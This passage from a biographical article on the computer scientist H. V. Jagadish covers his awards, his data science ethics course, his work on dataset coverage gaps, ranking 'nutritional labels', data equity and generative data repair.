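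| 2018 | Fellow of the American Association for the Advancement of Science | contributions to science |
| 2019 | Distinguished Faculty Achievement Award, University of Michigan | research and education |
| 2022 | Edgar F. Codd Distinguished University Professorship | scholarship, reputation, teaching and service |
| 2026 | SIGMOD Edgar F. Codd Innovations Award | work on database usability |

Some accounts also describe him as a fellow of the IEEE, the main professional body for electrical engineers. This is doubtful, because Jagadish lists only his other two fellowships on his web page, and the university also left this one out in 2022.

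The 2022 professorship is Michigan's highest honour for senior faculty. The university described Jagadish as one of the country's most visible and influential researchers in data science, and credited him with new structures and algorithms for handling new types of data. Recipients choose whom to name the professorship after, and Jagadish chose Codd, who earned his doctorate at Michigan and whose relational model is the basis of much of Jagadish's work.

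Jagadish won SIGMOD's 2026 Innovations Award, also named after Codd, which is given for research of lasting value to databases. He received it "for establishing usability as a first-class design principle in data management" and for starting a research agenda on how people interact with data systems. The citation fits the history, since he and his colleagues turned the argument of their 2007 paper into a programme of research. *Announcement for SIGMOD 2026 Awards* (Bonifati, Meliou and colleagues, 2026) misprints his name as "J. V. Jagadish", but the citation makes clear who is meant.

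## Research, teaching and public positions on data ethics

Jagadish studied how people use data for most of his career, and from about 2015 he also studied how that use affects people. In his essay for the Computing Research Association, he wrote that privacy was the obvious concern and that fairness had started to get attention, but that many other questions needed work. These included what makes a set of training data representative, how data scientists can make it hard for people to fudge their data, and who should oversee research in which the "experiment" is only a new analysis of existing data.

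He took up one such problem for a general audience in *The promise and perils of predictive policing based on big data* (2015). Suppose a typical citizen has a one-in-a-million chance of committing a murder, and a man who spends time with gang members has a one-in-a-thousand chance. He is a thousand times as likely to kill, so the police have a sound statistical reason to watch him, but 999 of every thousand such men are innocent. Jagadish had in mind a real case in Kansas City, where the police had warned a man that they were watching him because of his friends.

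He argued that perfect data would not remove the difficulty, because an algorithm finds correlations and can only return probabilities. Probabilities work well in aggregate. An insurer can set a fair premium from the daily chance of a burglary without knowing which houses burglars will enter. Acting against one person on the basis of a probability is much riskier and can make the prediction come true. If a patrol car follows a bad driver everywhere, the driver will get a ticket for every small offence and end up with a worse record.

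### Who should speak up

In his essay for the association, Jagadish also wrote that he felt strongly that technical people should speak up about data ethics. He argued that only they understand the algorithms, so if they stay silent, society will make decisions with less understanding of the technology.

One objection is that knowing how an algorithm works gives nobody special authority on what is right. In the policing example, a data scientist can point out that 999 of the thousand suspects are innocent, which a police chief may not have worked out. But technical expertise cannot settle how much harm the 999 should bear to stop the one murderer, and Jagadish left that question to his readers.

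His argument is therefore a good reason for data scientists to inform public decisions, but not to make them alone. He seems to accept this. In *The Many Facets of Data Equity* (2021), he, Julia Stoyanovich of New York University and Bill Howe of the University of Washington say that developers should involve the people a system affects before, during and after its development, and treat those people's experience as a form of expertise.

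The claim that only technical people understand the methods is too strong, though. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, investigated racial bias in COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. It published the data, which Jagadish's group later used in its research.

Jagadish also took the discussion to his own field. According to dblp, he co-authored the write-ups of two panels, "A Debate on Data and Algorithmic Ethics" at VLDB in 2018 and "The Responsibility Challenge for Data" at SIGMOD in 2019.

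### The online course

Jagadish thinks every data science degree should include ethics, and he made a free online course that other teachers could reuse. The course, *Data Science Ethics*, opened on edX in May 2016 and drew more than 4,500 learners in its first run, according to Joyce's *Building an Ethical Framework*. In *Impact of Data Science*, a University of Michigan interview before the launch, he said ethical guidelines become crucial once a technology affects society as much as data science does.

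The course takes about 20 hours and assumes no previous knowledge. It begins with what ethics are and then turns to informed consent. Informed consent grew out of medical experiments, and Jagadish argues that it works poorly for studies of old data or for the customers of online businesses. The course then covers ownership, privacy, anonymity, the validity of data and the fairness of algorithms. He treats privacy as the ability to control information about oneself, which is different from hiding it. A module on society covers "ossification", the tendency of algorithms to learn the present state of the world and make it harder to change. The University of Michigan's *Data Science Ethics* lists case studies including private data after a bankruptcy, Google's attempt to track flu, and predictive policing.

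Coursera's *Data Science Ethics* uses a simple form of utilitarianism, which judges actions by the good and harm they do, to give everyone a common starting point. It warns learners that their own moral sense may lead them to other conclusions and asks them to "resist that temptation" for now. The last teaching module reduces the subject to a two-point code of ethics for practitioners, though Coursera's outline does not state the two points. Learners must also create and evaluate codes of ethics.

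One learner complained that the teacher was an engineer, not a philosopher, that terms such as "appropriate" and "ethically right" shifted in meaning, and that no experts with other views appeared. The criticism is partly fair. A shared framework lets beginners get to the cases quickly, but it hides disagreement in the hardest ones. For example, a utilitarian may accept some harm to the 999 innocent men if it prevents enough murders, while someone who puts individual rights first may not. Another learner objected that the course relied on public pressure to make companies behave and neglected people's legal rights over their data.

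Most reviewers were happier, and the average rating on Coursera is 4.7 out of 5. Coursera reports that enrolment there rose from 41,378 in May 2024 to 57,655 in August 2026. These figures exclude edX and count everyone who signed up, whether or not they finished. Jagadish has also worked on bringing ethics into introductory programming courses, and wrote a short paper on the subject with two colleagues in 2022.

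### Finding who is missing from the data

A program trained on too few examples of a group may perform badly on that group, and the problem may not show in its average score. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) gives the example of a Nikon camera that was meant to warn photographers when someone had blinked. It judged many Asian people's open eyes to be closed.

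If race were the only attribute that mattered, anyone could count the rows for each race. Combinations of attributes are harder to check. A pattern fixes the values of some attributes and leaves the others open, so "women aged 65 and over" fixes sex and age but says nothing about smoking. The coverage of a pattern is the number of rows that match it. The user sets a threshold, often around 30, and any pattern with fewer rows is uncovered. Take a small, invented set of medical records:

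| age | women who smoke | women who do not | men who smoke | men who do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 65 | 80 | 130 | 90 | 140 |
| 65 and over | 8 | 14 | 12 | 42 |

The 232 women, 190 smokers and 76 people aged 65 and over each meet the threshold of 30. But only 22 women and 20 smokers are in that age group, so both patterns are uncovered. Three narrower patterns are also uncovered: older women who smoke (8), older women who do not (14) and older men who smoke (12).

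Listing the narrower three adds little, because every group inside an uncovered group is also uncovered. Asudeh and colleagues therefore look for maximal uncovered patterns, which are uncovered but become covered if the user drops any one of their conditions. This table has two, "older women" and "older smokers".

The next step is to decide what data to collect. The table needs eight more older women and ten more older smokers, but ten older women who smoke would fill both gaps. The three narrower groups would still be below 30, and bringing them all up to that threshold would take 56 people. The user has to choose how fine the coverage should be. Someone who knows the subject also has to rule out combinations that hardly exist, such as teenagers with graduate degrees.

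Checking every pattern soon becomes impractical, since ten attributes with five values each give about 60 million patterns. One of the paper's algorithms starts with the broadest patterns and skips the narrower versions of any that are uncovered. Another starts with the narrowest and adds up their counts. A third, DeepDiver, roughly matched or beat the faster of these two in every test. With a million Airbnb listings and up to 17 attributes, all three finished in under two minutes. Finding the smallest set of new data is also hard in general, so the program repeatedly picks the combination that fills the most remaining gaps, which gives a good answer but not always the best one.

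Asudeh and colleagues then tested whether gaps matter, using ProPublica's records of 6,889 people. Even with a threshold of ten, they found 65 maximal uncovered patterns across sex, age, race and marital status. The records included only two widowed Hispanic people, for example, and both had offended several times.

For their main experiment they trained a simple classifier to judge whether someone had reoffended. They set aside 20 of the 100 Hispanic women as a test group and trained the classifier on people from the other groups plus 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 of the remaining Hispanic women. With none included, accuracy on the test group was below 50 per cent. It improved as they added more, with smaller gains after about 40. Overall accuracy stayed at 76 per cent throughout, so a data scientist who looked only at that figure would have missed the problem.

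The test group was small, so each woman counted for five percentage points. The researchers also inferred who had reoffended from the number of earlier offences, which is not the same as predicting future offences. The main point still holds up well. In the same test on other groups, accuracy for women of "other races" was 39 per cent when they were left out of the training data, but for men of other races it was 59 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference to these men's records looking more like everyone else's. A low count is therefore a warning, but the harm depends on how much the missing people differ from the rest.

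Jagadish and his colleagues later extended the method to databases with several tables and to continuous values such as exact ages. In 2023 he co-wrote a survey of research on finding and fixing this kind of bias.

### A label for rankings

Rankings of job applicants, borrowers or universities can look more objective than they are. Yang, Stoyanovich and colleagues (2018), in *A Nutritional Label for Rankings*, a group that included Jagadish, presented a web tool called Ranking Facts. They compared it to the label on packaged food, which tells shoppers what they would otherwise need a chemistry lab to find out. It covers these points:

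| part of the label | what it shows |
|---|---|
| recipe | how the ranking works, such as which attributes count and their weights |
| ingredients | the attributes most closely associated with a high rank |
| stability | whether small changes to the data or weights would reorder the list |
| fairness | whether a chosen group does as well in the ranking as its numbers would suggest |
| diversity | the share of each category in the top ten and in the whole list |

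The recipe and the ingredients can differ. In a ranking of computer science departments, the recipe included students' average scores on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. But scores in the top ten were much like those in the whole list, so they had little effect on which departments ranked highest. The label also showed that every department in the top ten was large, so a student who wanted a small one would learn that the ranking was not much use to them.

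Stability matters because a ranked list looks more precise than it is when scores are close. If one department scores 80.1 and the next 80.0, a single extra publication might reverse their order.

Researchers could already examine algorithms from outside, through audits and reverse engineering, but these methods put the work on the people affected. Yang and colleagues argued that the work belongs to the vendor, which produced the ranking and is best placed to explain it. This is reasonable, though a vendor that writes its own label can choose flattering measures. Food labels are useful largely because the law fixes their contents. The label's fairness section offers three statistical tests, and the user has to judge which of them, if any, captures what is fair in the case at hand. In 2018 it could compare only two groups at a time, such as large and small departments.

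### Four kinds of data equity

Jagadish, Stoyanovich and Howe grouped these problems under the term "data equity". Unlike equality, which means treating everyone the same, equity takes account of people's different needs and circumstances. In *The Future of Privacy is Data Equity* (2020), they argued that designers of legal, social and technical systems for data-driven decisions should consider equity from the start, much as Jagadish had argued about usability in 2007. In their joint project, FIDES, they planned a data-sharing system that would reveal such risks and help people negotiate over them, as Keller (2021) explains in *Applying the FIDES Data Equity Framework to Pandemic Data Practices*.

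In *COVID-19 Brings Data Equity Challenges to the Fore* (2021), Jagadish and colleagues pointed out that officials were making important decisions quickly during the pandemic, based on unreliable sources and without the usual checks. They identified four kinds of data equity from dozens of cases.

Representation equity concerns whether the data give a fair picture of each group. Boston released a smartphone app that reported potholes. Better-off residents were more likely to own a smartphone and install the app, so streets in poor neighbourhoods would have been missing from the data. The city sent its own crews there with the app to collect the missing data.

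Feature equity is about having the right information on everyone in the data. If the data is pictured as a table, feature equity is roughly about missing columns, while representation is about missing rows. Many American medical records leave out race, which made it hard to study why COVID-19 hit some racial groups harder. Analysts sometimes estimate race from a person's postcode, but this can be badly wrong in cases such as a prison outbreak, where the patients may have little in common with the surrounding town.

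Access equity depends on who can see and use the data. A company has data on thousands of customers, while each customer knows only about their own dealings with it. Opening the data can help but may conflict with privacy. Medical records could save lives if more researchers had them, yet people have proved too easy to identify in supposedly anonymous data.

Outcome equity concerns what happens once a system is in use, when it can fail the people it serves even if it does well on its designers' measures. Boston, for example, used a computer to plan new bus routes that were cheaper to run and more equitable, but families rejected them because the changes disrupted their schedules.

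### What better data cannot repair

Some unfairness in data reflects unfairness in the world, and a more complete dataset won't remove it. Amazon once used records of its existing staff to develop software for screening job applicants. According to Jagadish and colleagues, there were few women in the data, and past discrimination had kept those few from doing as well as they could have. The software rated most women as unsuitable, and Amazon cancelled the project before launch. Adding records of more women would have improved the coverage, but if discrimination had held those women back too, the software might have made the same mistake with more confidence.

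Crime records have a similar flaw. The police record jaywalking or minor drug possession mostly where they patrol, and officers' choices about whom to let off have historically been racially biased. If a department uses these records to decide where to patrol next, it will find more offences in the same places. In the coverage experiment, adding records of Hispanic women made the classifier better at matching the records but could not remove this kind of bias from them.

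Jagadish had become more sceptical on this point since 2015, when he wrote that sending more officers to neighbourhoods with a high risk of burglary seemed "a win all around". The two views are compatible, since victims usually report burglaries themselves, but in 2015 he said little about how patrols shape the data.

Jagadish and colleagues warn that work on data equity can turn into "happy talk", which celebrates difference without seriously challenging inequality. They would prefer some systems to have equity as their purpose, such as a program that helps patients get the most from their insurance claims when insurers use models to pay as little as possible. In the journal version of the paper, *The Many Facets of Data Equity* (2023), they also criticise data scientists' habit of isolating narrow problems that have technical solutions.

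One of their arguments is weak. They write that researchers would have solved fairness by now if it could be reduced to a mathematical constraint, but many clearly stated mathematical problems have stayed open for decades. Their examples are more convincing. Most of Jagadish's own research in this area is still technical, which is consistent with his view that technical tools help but are not enough.

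### Generative AI and accountability

A program may be able to generate missing data that nobody can collect. *Chameleon* (2024), by Mahdi Erfanian, Jagadish and Abolfazl Asudeh, uses foundation models, large AI models that can do many different tasks, to fill gaps in collections that include images. The system first selects which combinations of attributes to generate so that it can close the gaps with as few new items as possible. It then gives the model a description, an existing item as a guide and a mask that marks which part to change. It tests whether each result fits the rest of the data and whether its quality matches that of real examples. The system discards results that fail either test and can learn which guides succeed most often.

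An image classifier trained on the repaired data had a significantly smaller performance gap between the uncovered groups and the rest. It is less certain whether synthetic people can fully replace real ones. The model that generates them may also have learned from few examples of the same group, and a dataset with hardly any real members of that group provides little to check the synthetic ones against. Collecting real data, as Boston did with its potholes, is safer where possible.

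Other papers from 2024 include one on reducing unfairness to subgroups in machine learning and another on making language models more truthful. In June 2026, Jagadish still wrote on his web page that data scientists have a responsibility to ensure that people use their inventions ethically, and that he was particularly interested in data equity systems.

His work on generative AI has been technical, and he does not seem to have published a policy position on it. The World Economic Forum's paper on data equity and generative AI, by Stonier, Woodman and colleagues (2023), uses similar language, but he is not one of its authors. He has no known public position on catastrophic or long-term risks from AI.

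He has been clearer about accountability for automated decisions in general. Jagadish and colleagues call privacy policies a "tiny step" towards fairer access to information. They say the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, takes a more substantial one by giving people the right to see data about themselves. They also criticise companies for guarding their data so tightly that outsiders cannot check it for unfairness. They argue that job applicants screened by software should know which qualifications it used and why these matter for the job.

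Jagadish and colleagues also want people to be able to challenge a result, because an explanation is of limited use to someone who cannot act on it. Their model is the American credit score. Borrowers may not know the exact formula, but they can see what lenders have reported about them and dispute errors. Jagadish and colleagues consider this system far from perfect, but they think most newer systems are much worse.
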